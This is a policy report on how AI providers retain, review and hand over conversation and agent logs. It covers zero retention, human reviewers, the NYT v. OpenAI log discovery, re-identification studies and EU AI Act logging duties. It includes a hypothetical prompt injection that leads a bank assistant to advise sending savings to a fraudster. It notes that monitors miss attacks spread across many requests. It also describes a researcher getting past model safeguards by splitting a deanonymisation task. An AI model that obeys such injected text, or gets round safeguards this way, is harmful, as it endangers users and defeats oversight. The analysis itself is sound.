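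The effect on an investigation depends on whether the customer kept its own log. For example, a bank's assistant might read a web page containing malicious instructions and start advising people to move their savings to a fraudster's account. The model's developer would still have account details and usage statistics, but it could not recover the page or the replies, or search other customers' traffic for assistants that had read the same page. If the bank kept no log, victims' screenshots might be the only remaining evidence. The developer would also struggle to defend itself if the bank blamed the model for something a bank employee had written.

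OpenAI makes an exception for images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps because the law requires it to report them. Some API features also store data even for customers with a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It could then keep flagged content and have people read it, but it must first notify the customer in writing. This notice protects honest businesses from secret surveillance, but it would also warn a customer engaged in such activity to stop.

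From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required organisations with zero-retention agreements to accept 30-day storage if they wanted to use either of its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the requirement would be unpopular and might lose it business, but called it essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests.

Anthropic has since loosened its retention policy. *Covered Models* still lists 30 days as the default minimum for Fable 5.2, released in November, but eligible customers can get temporary zero retention for their own internal applications. Real-time classifiers still check that traffic, but by Anthropic's own reasoning they cannot catch attacks that become visible only across many requests. The company is therefore accepting a risk that it had called serious enough to justify losing customers.

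Anthropic and OpenAI are developing similar replacements. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing keeps conversations on the customer's infrastructure or in encrypted storage for which the customer holds the keys. Automated systems look for patterns across the conversations, and OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that analyses a rolling window of traffic in the customer's own cloud account and sends any flags to the customer.

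This is better for investigators than keeping nothing, because a record exists. It works well when a criminal has stolen an employee's login, since the employer has the evidence and wants to find out what happened. It is much less useful if the employer is responsible, because a firm that used a model to deceive its clients would hold the logs of the deception, and under OpenAI's design it could choose whether to share them with OpenAI. An injured client would probably need a court order to get them.

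How Google treats business customers' data depends partly on their contracts. When its classifiers flag a prompt, Google may store it for up to 90 days, but it exempts customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement from this logging by default. Having negotiated such an agreement is little indication of how dangerous a customer's use of a model might be. But when customers use other companies' most advanced models, including Claude Fable, through Google's cloud, Google logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days unless the model's developer has approved an exemption.

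### What personal agents leave behind

An agent with access to email and shopping accounts produces more kinds of records than a chatbot does. According to Google's unusually specific notice, Gemini collects the model's "thinking steps", content from connected apps such as email, and data from the remote browser it uses for tasks, including screen captures and the cookies that keep a user logged in to websites. Remote-browser tasks work only if the user has turned on the setting that saves activity, so they are unavailable to anyone who wants the 72-hour retention period.

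The records then spread across several services. Disconnecting an email account from Gemini does not delete what Gemini has already saved from it, and deleting Gemini's record does not remove what other apps received. An August 2026 version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that shopping carts and orders go into Google Wallet, and that payments through Google Pay go into a separate transaction history. Someone investigating a mistaken purchase could therefore prove the payment long after the user had deleted the conversation, but would need the conversation to find out whether the user asked for the purchase or the agent misunderstood.

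OpenAI appears to keep agent records longer than ordinary chats. Magic Mirror Security, a security vendor summarising OpenAI's documentation, reports that OpenAI keeps screenshots and action logs from ChatGPT's agent mode until the user deletes the chat, then removes them within 90 days. DataNorth's *ChatGPT Data Privacy* gives the same figure for cloud browsing sessions. The extra 60 days would help with purchases that people notice late, but a screenshot of someone's inbox can also outlast the deleted chat that explains why the agent opened it.

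Meta says it keeps a full audit trail of what its Muse agent does, according to Techlicious. A second system, Sentinel, reviews each internet request before Muse sends it, and Meta stores passwords and payment details where Muse cannot see them. This could make the audit trail safer to keep, because a record of a purchase does not need to contain the card number. Meta has also promised a version with end-to-end encryption, but it is unclear how anyone but the user could then open the trail after an accident.

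### Who reads the conversations

A class action in September 2026 concerned the outside reviewers who read ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's standing policy tells users about such reviewers. The company allows authorised staff and outside service providers to read consumer content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support or fix faults, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. Users can opt out only of model improvement. OpenAI says it logs all access, limits access to people who need it, and requires its personnel to complete privacy training first.

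Google sends some chats to human reviewers, including outside contractors, who judge whether the replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful. It disconnects a chat from the user's account before a contractor receives it. This protects the user to some extent, though messages can still contain the user's name or other identifying details. It also prevents users from having the reviewed copies deleted, because Google can no longer tell whose chats they were.

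An investigator could use three years of these detached copies of reviewed chats to show that Gemini often gave a certain kind of bad medical advice, but the copies would not help a family find out what Gemini told one particular patient. Turning off saved activity or using a temporary chat stops review for product improvement, but Google may still use human reviewers to protect the company, its users and the public.

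Anthropic describes tighter controls for the business data it began storing in June. By default, none of its staff can read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Such a log can deter employees from looking up people they know, and it gives investigators evidence about the reviewers as well as the users. Anthropic's notice applies these commitments to organisations that previously had zero retention and excludes consumers, whose chats are often more intimate. Some companies also use automated summaries so their staff need to read less.

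### The Canadian investigation

Users may not have agreed to human review just because a help article discloses it. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (6 May 2026) describes how four Canadian privacy regulators examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began. The regulators accepted that OpenAI had a legitimate need to use some conversations for training and that the benefits were proportionate to the remaining privacy risk. But the federal, Alberta and British Columbia regulators found that OpenAI should have obtained express consent, partly because many users were probably unaware that human trainers might review what they wrote. Quebec's regulator found that the default setting should have kept chats out of training.

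The regulators found that OpenAI had released the models without finalising a formal policy for keeping and deleting personal information. It had set retention periods for various kinds of data, but not for material collected from public websites, which it stored for as long as it needed it to train successive models. These findings are about how older models were developed, so they do not show that OpenAI breaks its current 30-day rule for deleted chats.

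A user who has been harmed can ask a company for their records without suing it, which may be the cheapest way to start an investigation. The regulators found that the files from ChatGPT's export tool were hard to read and did not always contain everything OpenAI held or disclosed about the user. Users could request more, but OpenAI had not made it easy to find out how. Someone relying on the export could therefore wrongly conclude that a record did not exist.

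People who had never used ChatGPT but appeared in its training data had even less access. OpenAI would give them information only if it could verify that the material was uniquely about them. A person with a common name might learn only that the name appeared somewhere in the data. OpenAI also told the regulators that it could not feasibly remove a person's information from a trained model, so it blocked the information from ChatGPT's answers and filtered it out of future training.

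### Camera glasses

Camera glasses make the problems of consent and review much harder. In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that workers in Nairobi were labelling footage from Meta's Ray-Ban glasses for the contractor Sama. The workers said they had seen bank cards and people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. Their accounts are good evidence that such footage reached reviewers, but they do not establish how often.

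Labelling images by hand helps a company find out where its system fails. If the glasses read "50 mg" on a medicine packet as "5 mg", the transcript may look normal, and a reviewer needs the picture to spot the mistake. That picture may also show the bathroom where the user was standing. The available protections can be limited. Under its rules for the Quest headset, Meta changes the pitch of voice recordings before people review them, which makes a speaker harder to recognise but doesn't hide what the speaker said. Blurring faces in a video has a similar weakness, because a bedroom, a tattoo or a letter on the table can still identify someone.

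Glasses that describe a scene and read text aloud can help many blind people sort the post, check a use-by date or find the right door, while leaving both hands free for a cane, a guide dog or a child. The alternative is often to ask a sighted relative or neighbour, which also reduces their privacy if they need help reading a letter from a clinic or a pregnancy test.

This dependence weakens consent. A sighted customer who dislikes the terms can read the letter without the glasses, but a blind customer who refuses the terms may lose the ability to read it alone. A blind customer's agreement is therefore weak evidence that they accept that a stranger may see the image. Blind customers also have less control over what they share, because they cannot first check the picture for a mirror, an open laptop or another person in the background.

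Meta could reduce the pressure by letting people use the service without having their data reviewed. Quest users can already turn off the storage of voice recordings and still use the assistant. Meta then deletes each recording immediately after processing it, although it stores text transcripts by default. An equivalent choice for images would let a blind person use the glasses without sending pictures of their home to a contractor. But if the glasses misread a medicine label, the picture would be gone unless the user could choose to save it when reporting the mistake, which they might not discover until they became ill.

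None of these settings gives bystanders a choice. A partner walking out of the shower or a patient in a waiting room has accepted no terms and has no account for finding or deleting the footage. People who notice a recording light and know what it means can tell that a camera is on, but they have not been asked for permission. Google tells Gemini users to get permission before they record people in a live chat. This makes the person wearing or holding the camera responsible, and a blind wearer may not know that anyone else is in the room.

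## Twenty million ChatGPT logs in a copyright case

A court can override a company's published retention periods, as one did with OpenAI's in May 2025 in a copyright lawsuit. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build ChatGPT, and other publishers, including the Daily News and Ziff Davis, later joined the case. They claimed, among other things, that ChatGPT repeated their articles to users. The best evidence for that was in users' conversations, so the publishers asked for them.

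### The preservation order

On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete. These logs contain both users' prompts and ChatGPT's replies, and the order covered chats that users had asked OpenAI to erase. According to an OpenAI notice quoted by Willison, a software developer and blogger, the order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to most API customers. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention.

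In her *Order* of 16 May, Wang (2025) refused to reconsider. She repeated a hypothetical she had put to OpenAI in January, in which a user gets around the Times's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the chats. OpenAI argued that it already had tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add little. Wang replied that OpenAI was assuming people delete the same kinds of chats as they keep.

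That assumption can greatly affect the result. Suppose users delete a tenth of their conversations, and one in 100,000 of the chats they keep reproduces an article, compared with one in 10,000 of those they delete. The true rate is then 1.9 in 100,000, but a sample of the surviving chats would find only about half of that. If the two rates are equal, the deletions do not bias the result.

Neither side had public figures to settle the question. In June, District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were infringing copyright. Altman proposed his "AI privilege" that same month, while OpenAI was fighting the order.

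OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under terms the parties had agreed in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep what it had already preserved, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). It also had to keep preserving the output of certain accounts the parties had chosen. In October, OpenAI complained in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) that the Times was still demanding user data from April to September.

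Suppose that in June 2025 a woman in Ohio deleted a chat about a miscarriage, expecting OpenAI to erase it within 30 days. Under these terms, OpenAI had to keep its copy even after the order ended, though it could have deleted the chat if she had lived in France.

### How the parties chose a sample

OpenAI compresses old conversations for long-term storage, after which it can search them only by a little metadata, such as the date. OpenAI (2025) told the court that to find every chat mentioning The New York Times, it would first have to decompress billions of conversations. The parties therefore agreed to study a sample, but disagreed about its size.

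The publishers first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers accepted but reserved the right to ask for more. They and their expert had estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 per cent of conversations were relevant to their works. That range allows a rough comparison of the three proposals. When relevant conversations are this rare, the 95 per cent margin of error, as a share of the estimated rate, is about 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of relevant conversations in the sample.

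| Sample size | Relevant chats expected | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 14,000 to 84,000 | About 2% to 1% |
| 120 million | 1,200 to 7,200 | About 6% to 2% |
| 20 million | 200 to 1,200 | About 14% to 6% |

Twenty million logs are enough to estimate how often ChatGPT reproduced articles overall, but they are less useful for tracking changes over time. If spread evenly over those 24 months, the sample would contain between 8 and 50 relevant chats a month, and fewer for any one newspaper.

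In August 2025 the publishers selected nearly 20 million conversations from a list of metadata. OpenAI then had to retrieve each one, decompress it, parse it into readable prompts and replies, and run software that removes names, contact details and identifying numbers. It estimated this would take about 12 weeks, compared with 36 weeks for 120 million conversations. Six times as many conversations would take only three times as long, which suggests that about seven weeks of the work was set-up needed for any large sample.

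### Why the court ordered all 20 million

In October the publishers asked for the whole sample. OpenAI refused and offered only the conversations that a search connected to the publishers' works. It would search for agreed terms and for n-grams, runs of consecutive words that also appear in an article. For the other conversations, the publishers would get labels from classifiers showing, for example, how many people used ChatGPT for news. By the publishers' estimate, lawyers would then have read between 200 and 1,200 relevant conversations, plus any false matches.

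In her *Order* of 7 November, Wang told OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs. She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why de-identification and the existing protective order, which restricts what the parties may do with confidential evidence, were inadequate. She also pointed to a case in which music publishers had obtained a full sample of 5 million records from Anthropic. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered that sample, so the judge in that case never had to weigh users' privacy against a demand for the whole sample.

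Under the federal rules, evidence that one side demands must be relevant and proportional to the needs of the case. Judges compare its likely value with the burden of producing it. In early December Wang refused to reconsider. She found that conversations reproducing articles were relevant to the publishers' claims, and that the rest were relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. OpenAI argued in part that people mostly use ChatGPT for purposes unrelated to the publishers' work, and ordinary conversations are evidence for or against that. She considered users' privacy concerns "sincere" but the burden minimal, because OpenAI had cut the sample from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million and was de-identifying it, and the protective order applied.

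OpenAI also told users that only the Times's outside lawyers and their hired technical consultants could see the conversations, a kind of restriction lawyers call "attorneys' eyes only". It keeps the conversations from the newspaper's reporters and executives, but users still have no say in who reads them.

OpenAI cited two precedents in its appeal to Stein. In *S.E.C. v. Rajaratnam*, an appeals court had stopped the wholesale disclosure of thousands of wiretapped calls involving hundreds of innocent people. In *Nichols v. Noom*, a judge had allowed only searches of customers' chats with a weight-loss company, partly to protect what the customers had written about food anxieties and stress. OpenAI also pointed out that Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its staff's logs from a tool built on OpenAI's models. It asked why private details that identified nobody deserved protection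 in the Times's logs but not in the logs of ChatGPT users who could not object.

Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance. According to the law firm Pearl Cohen, he considered the privacy interests weaker than in the wiretap case because users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI. Rakoff used similar reasoning against Heppner a month later. This reasoning is more persuasive for distinguishing the logs from secret recordings than for describing what users agreed to, since few people asking ChatGPT about a rash would expect a newspaper's lawyers to read the question.

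Stein reviewed Wang's orders for clear error. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, he held that OpenAI had cited no authority requiring the least burdensome method, or requiring Wang to explain why she had rejected OpenAI's proposal. His ruling therefore does not establish that the search proposal was inadequate. The same article suggests a practical objection to the proposal. The side that runs a search controls the tools and the matching rules, and its opponent cannot check what the search missed. For example, an n-gram search might overlook a close paraphrase, and the publishers would have had to rely on OpenAI's classifiers to test OpenAI's defence.

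The publishers' lawyers did not necessarily need access to every chat to address those concerns. A neutral expert could have run the publishers' searches, checked a random sample of the conversations that did not match, and released only the relevant ones. The parties had already agreed to a more limited arrangement, reported by MLex, in which the publishers would receive counts of how often keywords appeared, not linked to any chat or identifiable user. The parties cannot tell from such counts whether ChatGPT copied a paragraph or merely named the newspaper, but the counts can help them decide which conversations to read.

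### Redactions, deletions and more logs

OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025, after Wang refused to pause production during the appeal. OpenAI's software had made more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. At a hearing a month later, Wang called the volume "frankly mindboggling" and told OpenAI to redo the work with fewer redactions (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*). OpenAI produced a new version on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

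The publishers say that even this version hid many of their names and web addresses, which made it harder to search. A tool that removes every name to protect users can also remove a journalist's byline or a newspaper's web address, which are some of the best clues to a passage's source. Incident investigators would have the same trouble with a log that masked the sender of a malicious email.

News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers' July motion for sanctions, alleges that OpenAI replaced more than a million of the conversations selected for the sample because it had kept deleting logs while the preservation order was in force. It replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. The publishers' lawyers say this left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up articles online while answering. That would bias the sample against the publishers, since copying from a recent article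 is easiest to find in those conversations.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) quotes her instruction that the parties agree on how to de-identify them. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the logs predate a filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. This makes them especially useful for showing how ChatGPT behaved without it.

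According to the sanctions motion, OpenAI had assembled the larger collection and removed personal details from it by June 2023. The publishers say that OpenAI used it in internal tests but told the court for two years that it could not readily search its logs. They also accuse it of compressing tens of billions of consumer conversations, deleting billions more and destroying nearly all its API logs after the Times sued. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to tell the jury that the logs would have shown substantial copying. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) quotes a lawyer for the Daily News who accuses the company of "hiding and destroying evidence".

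This is one side's account, and the public version blacks out much of the testimony behind it. In August, OpenAI replied that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The court appears not to have published a ruling on the motion. Some of the conflict may come from different meanings of "search", because searching a prepared collection of 78 million chats is much easier than searching a compressed archive of billions. But if OpenAI did conceal a searchable collection, Wang had good reason not to let the company choose which conversations the publishers saw.

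Wang said in February that there was an "ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied with her preservation order. The publishers' lawyers say OpenAI's witness admitted that the company had considered how to comply and then taken no steps, though the testimony is blacked out. If they are right, some chats that users deleted were lost despite the order to keep them. Investigators cannot assume that a signed legal hold has preserved the data.

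### Why removing names is not enough

Two OpenAI witnesses told the court that the company's software was not designed to remove private information that does not directly identify someone, such as medical details, finances or confidential source code. A stranger can therefore read about a user's illness, even without knowing who the user is, and the details in a conversation may together reveal who wrote it.

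For example, a woman tells ChatGPT that she teaches physics, grew up in Portugal and has just been diagnosed with lupus. She lives in a city with 600,000 adults. If one in 5,000 of them teaches physics, there are 120 physics teachers. If one in 200 of those teachers grew up in Portugal, the expected number is 0.6, so she is probably the only one. A colleague who recognises her from her job and childhood then learns that she has lupus. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two facts are independent, but the method is realistic.

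OpenAI's brief cites a 2006 incident in which the internet company AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names. Two New York Times reporters identified one of the users from her searches. That took skilled people some time, but language models can now do much of the same work by picking out revealing details, searching the web and comparing candidates.

*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing identifiers from a text protects the rest of the information in it. A simulated attacker who knew a few harmless facts about a person used them to find the matching record in a cleaned dataset, then read what else it contained. A commercial tool from Microsoft's Azure service failed to protect 74 per cent of the information in a set of medical records. The records came from exam questions about patients, so the test shows how much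 information survived the cleaning, but not that anyone could have found a real person.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Li tried to identify real people from interviews that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. An AI system had interviewed 1,250 professionals about their use of AI. Li examined 24 of the interviews with scientists, using widely available models that could search the web, and linked six to specific published works, which in some cases pointed to a single interviewee. Li avoided the models' safeguards by dividing the job into harmless-looking tasks. The success rate of one in four would probably be lower for the general public, because scientists publish detailed accounts of their work, which makes them unusually easy to find.

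*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test. A model extracted revealing details from pseudonymous accounts, searched a second set of profiles for similar people, and then reasoned about the best candidates. One experiment matched users of the technology forum Hacker News to their LinkedIn profiles. Others matched Reddit users across film communities, or matched the earlier and later halves of one person's history. At best, the system found 68 per cent of the correct matches, and 90 per cent of the matches it proposed were right. The best older method found almost none at that level of accuracy. The researchers could check the Hacker News results only for people who had publicly connected their two accounts, and such people may be less careful about privacy than others. The system also worked from whole posting histories, which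 are much longer than most ChatGPT conversations.

None of these experiments used the conversations from the copyright case, where sampling provides some protection. If OpenAI had 20 billion conversations to draw from, the sample included one in 1,000. Someone with 500 conversations would then have about a 40 per cent chance of appearing in it and about a 9 per cent chance of appearing more than once. A reader could therefore seldom combine details from several of that person's chats, although a single conversation containing a pasted CV could be enough to identify them.

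Incident investigators usually need a user's complete history rather than a random sample. To understand how ChatGPT responded to Van Rootselaar over several months, they would want all of her conversations in order. A complete history is also the easiest kind of record to re-identify, even after software has removed the names. Privacy therefore depends much more on the rules about who may read an incident log than it did in the copyright case.

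### Logs kept for other purposes

Once the ChatGPT logs were relevant to a lawsuit, it made little difference that users had not written them, and OpenAI had not stored them, as evidence about journalism. The same could happen to a log that a company keeps only to investigate accidents. A record of an assistant's medical mistakes, for example, could interest an insurer, an employer in a dispute with the patient, or a publisher whose textbook the assistant had quoted.

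In a letter, the publishers' lawyers called OpenAI's concern for users' privacy a "pretext" for withholding evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2025). Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argued more broadly in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much data. Collecting less is the surest protection against later demands for data but, like zero data retention, it can leave investigators without the conversation they need.

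A company can reduce the conflict by making its logs easier to separate. In January 2025 OpenAI told the court that it had no way to preserve only the conversations that referred to the publishers' work. The publishers dispute this, but four months later Wang ordered OpenAI to keep everything it would otherwise delete. A company that could reliably find the relevant conversations would be better placed to ask for a narrower order and could go on deleting the rest. But a searchable archive also makes any one person's conversations easier to find.

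## The logging duty in the EU AI Act

The New York Times could demand ChatGPT conversations only because OpenAI had stored them. The European Union's AI Act requires some companies to create logs and keep them for at least six months. The duty covers only "high-risk" systems, a legal category that excludes most chat assistants, and starts in December 2027 at the earliest. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text with the changes marked.

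### What a high-risk system must record

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events that help people notice when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially. It must also help the provider monitor the system after sale and the deployer monitor it in use. The provider is the company that markets the system under its own name, and the deployer is an organisation that uses it, such as a bank or a council.

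The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, which is recognising people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who checked the result. The article does not mention prompts, replies or reasoning traces.

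Even that record is far from complete. If a camera at a station scans 40,000 faces in a day and reports three matches, the Act requires the log to include the three matching images but does not require the other 39,997. Leaving those out protects passers-by, but if the system failed to recognise a wanted man, the image it got wrong might not be in the log for an investigator to find.

The Act defines "input data" as the data a system receives and bases its output on, which would include a prompt. Legislators used that term in the biometric list but not in the general rule, so the general rule is hard to read as requiring logs of whole conversations.

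However, some events are hard to understand without content. Suppose a recruitment tool ranks a woman last because it mistakes her maternity leave for unemployment. An investigator could not find the mistake from the time, model version and ranking alone, and would need the relevant line of her CV or the tool's summary of it. The provider could log that line and leave out the rest of the CV, including her address and photograph. Article 12 largely leaves this choice to the provider.

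### Who keeps the logs

Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. With a cloud service, the provider will usually hold the logs. If a council runs the software on its own servers, it may hold the only copy. Authorities can ask the provider for its logs if they give reasons.

Providers and deployers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Six months is short for harms that develop slowly. If the rule had applied to ChatGPT, the six-month minimum for the conversations that led to Jesse Van Rootselaar's ban would have ended in December 2025, about two months before the shooting.

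Providers must keep technical documentation and quality-management records much longer than logs, until ten years after the system goes on the market. An investigator may therefore find a good account of how a company designed a system but no record of the session in which the system hurt someone.

The rules also have a gap for products people use at home. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using a system for personal, non-professional purposes. If a device stores its log only on the owner's phone, the owner has no duty to keep it and the provider does not control it. Storing the log this way is good for privacy, but resetting the phone after an accident may destroy the only record.

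### When the duties apply

The EU planned to apply most of the high-risk rules from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The new dates depend on whether a system is high-risk because of its use, under Annex III of the Act, or because it is part of a regulated product, under Annex I.

| Duty | Listed uses (Annex III) | Regulated products (Annex I) |
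|---|---|---|
| Build in logging (Article 12) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Provider keeps logs (Article 19) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Deployer keeps logs (Article 26(6)) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Formally 2 August 2026 | Formally 2 August 2026 |

In practice, the reporting duty in Article 73 probably won't apply to any system until December 2027. The article binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. The postponement did not change the article's own date. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, part of an online edition of the Act, gives that date as 2 August 2026.

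### Assistants and devices outside the high-risk class

Annex III covers uses such as ranking job applicants, marking students' work, deciding who gets public benefits, pricing health insurance and prioritising emergency patients. A general chatbot, an email assistant or a shopping agent is not on the list if people use it as its maker intends. The maker's instructions, marketing and technical documents determine the intended use, so a user who confides in ChatGPT as if it were a therapist does not make it high-risk. An employer who adapts a general assistant to rank job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the logging duty.

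Emotion recognition is high-risk only when a system works from biometric data, which includes physical and behavioural characteristics. A companion app that infers sadness from the sound of a user's voice would be high-risk, but one that infers it from typed words generally would not, even though the typed conversation may reveal more.

Glasses that read the post aloud or describe a room also fall outside Annex III. They could still be high-risk under Annex I if they were a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needed safety approval from an independent body. The July amendments exclude systems that people use only for convenience or for help unrelated to safety. They also exclude products that need independent approval only for reasons such as radio interference, which matters for wireless glasses.

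A system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone's health. A tool that warns a blind pedestrian about traffic would probably qualify, and one that reads medicine labels arguably would too. But neither would be high-risk on this ground unless the product also needed independent safety approval, for example as a medical device.

Face recognition could also bring assistive glasses into the high-risk class. Glasses that tell a blind wearer which friend has just walked in may be performing remote biometric identification. If so, they would have to log the image that produced each match, which would include the friend's face. Glasses that only describe scenes do not have to keep this log.

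### Reporting serious incidents

The Act defines a serious incident as a fault or event that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition excludes events that could have caused harm but did not, which the OECD classifies as hazards.

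The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit falls to 10 days if someone has died, and to 2 days for incidents involving critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider can send an incomplete report first. Makers of medical devices report most incidents under separate rules.

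These deadlines run from the day the company learns of the incident, so they do not help if the logs are deleted before anyone connects the harm to the system. After reporting, the provider must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. Article 73 does not similarly require the provider to preserve the logs.

The July amendments partly fill that gap. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can now order a company to keep all the data and documents the Office considers necessary for checking compliance with the Act. The Office supervises many of the largest companies' systems, including most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. An order could therefore cover systems outside the high-risk class, but only to check compliance with the rules that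 apply to them.

Such an order could resemble the one Ona Wang made in the copyright case. But the AI Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so it could not pass conversations to a newspaper suing over copyright. That limit does not cover the copy on the company's servers, which a court might still order the company to hand over.

Companies have little detailed guidance on Article 73. The European Commission had to issue it by August 2025 but published only a draft that September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes that the draft does not cover the most powerful general-purpose models, which have their own reporting duty.

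### What the GDPR requires

The AI Act leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, in force. A company that must keep a log under the Act must also follow the GDPR, and several GDPR rules limit what the company can put in the log.

Data minimisation means collecting only what is adequate, relevant and necessary for a stated purpose. Storage limitation means keeping data in a form that identifies people for no longer than that purpose requires. The GDPR also bans processing "special categories" of data, including information about health, sex life, sexual orientation, religion and political opinions, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, legal claims, and substantial public interest under a law with suitable safeguards.

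Users can ask a company to erase their data, for example when the company no longer needs it or when they withdraw the consent it relied on. The company can refuse to the extent that it needs the data to comply with a legal obligation or to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. Other exceptions cover freedom of expression, public health and some research.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, while the GDPR allows processing that a legal obligation requires, so the two laws are slightly circular. The most workable reading is that the minimum applies to the events Article 12 covers, and the GDPR limits how much personal detail the company records about each event.

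Special categories of personal data are a harder problem because Articles 12 and 19 of the AI Act contain no permission to process them for incident logs. A provider therefore has to find an exception in the GDPR. The Act does expressly permit companies to process these data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias, and the European Union widened that permission in July to cover more companies and systems.

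### Keeping one recording for six months or five years

Suppose a voice companion app that infers its users' moods goes on sale in Germany in January 2028. On 3 March a user called Lena talks to it about drinking and self-harm. The app labels her "calm" and does not show her a crisis number. The company's servers hold a short event record, a transcript and the audio.

| Part of the log | Reason to keep it for six months | Reason to keep it for five years |
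|---|---|---|
| Event record: time, model version, mood label, whether a warning appeared | Articles 12 and 19 probably require it | A claim or investigation about this session |
| Transcript | It would show that she mentioned self-harm and what the app replied | A dispute about the app's replies |
| Audio | It would show whether the mood label was wrong, because the app judged her voice | A dispute about the label itself |

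The provider can justify the event record most easily because it has a legal obligation to keep it and the record contains little beyond a label. But the label may still be health data if the session is about self-harm, so the provider would probably ask for explicit consent when Lena signs up. It could instead argue that the AI Act serves a substantial public interest, though the lack of an express permission weakens that argument.

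To keep the audio for six months, the provider must explain why the other records are not enough. It has a good argument, because nobody can judge from a transcript whether Lena sounded calm. That supports keeping some audio, but not necessarily every user's. The provider could keep the audio for six months only when a user mentions self-harm and the app shows no warning, and delete the rest after 30 days. It would then lose recordings of some failures it had not anticipated. It should also encrypt the recordings and record who opens them.

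The chance that someone might one day sue would not justify keeping the session for five years, because the same argument would cover every user. But if Lena goes to hospital on 10 April 2028 and her family complains, the GDPR's exception for legal claims covers her session. Under the EU's new product liability rules, which cover software that goes on the market after 9 December 2026, people generally have three years to sue from when they learn of the harm, the defect and who is responsible. If Lena sued early in 2031 and the case took two years, the provider would need the recording until 2033, about five years after the session.

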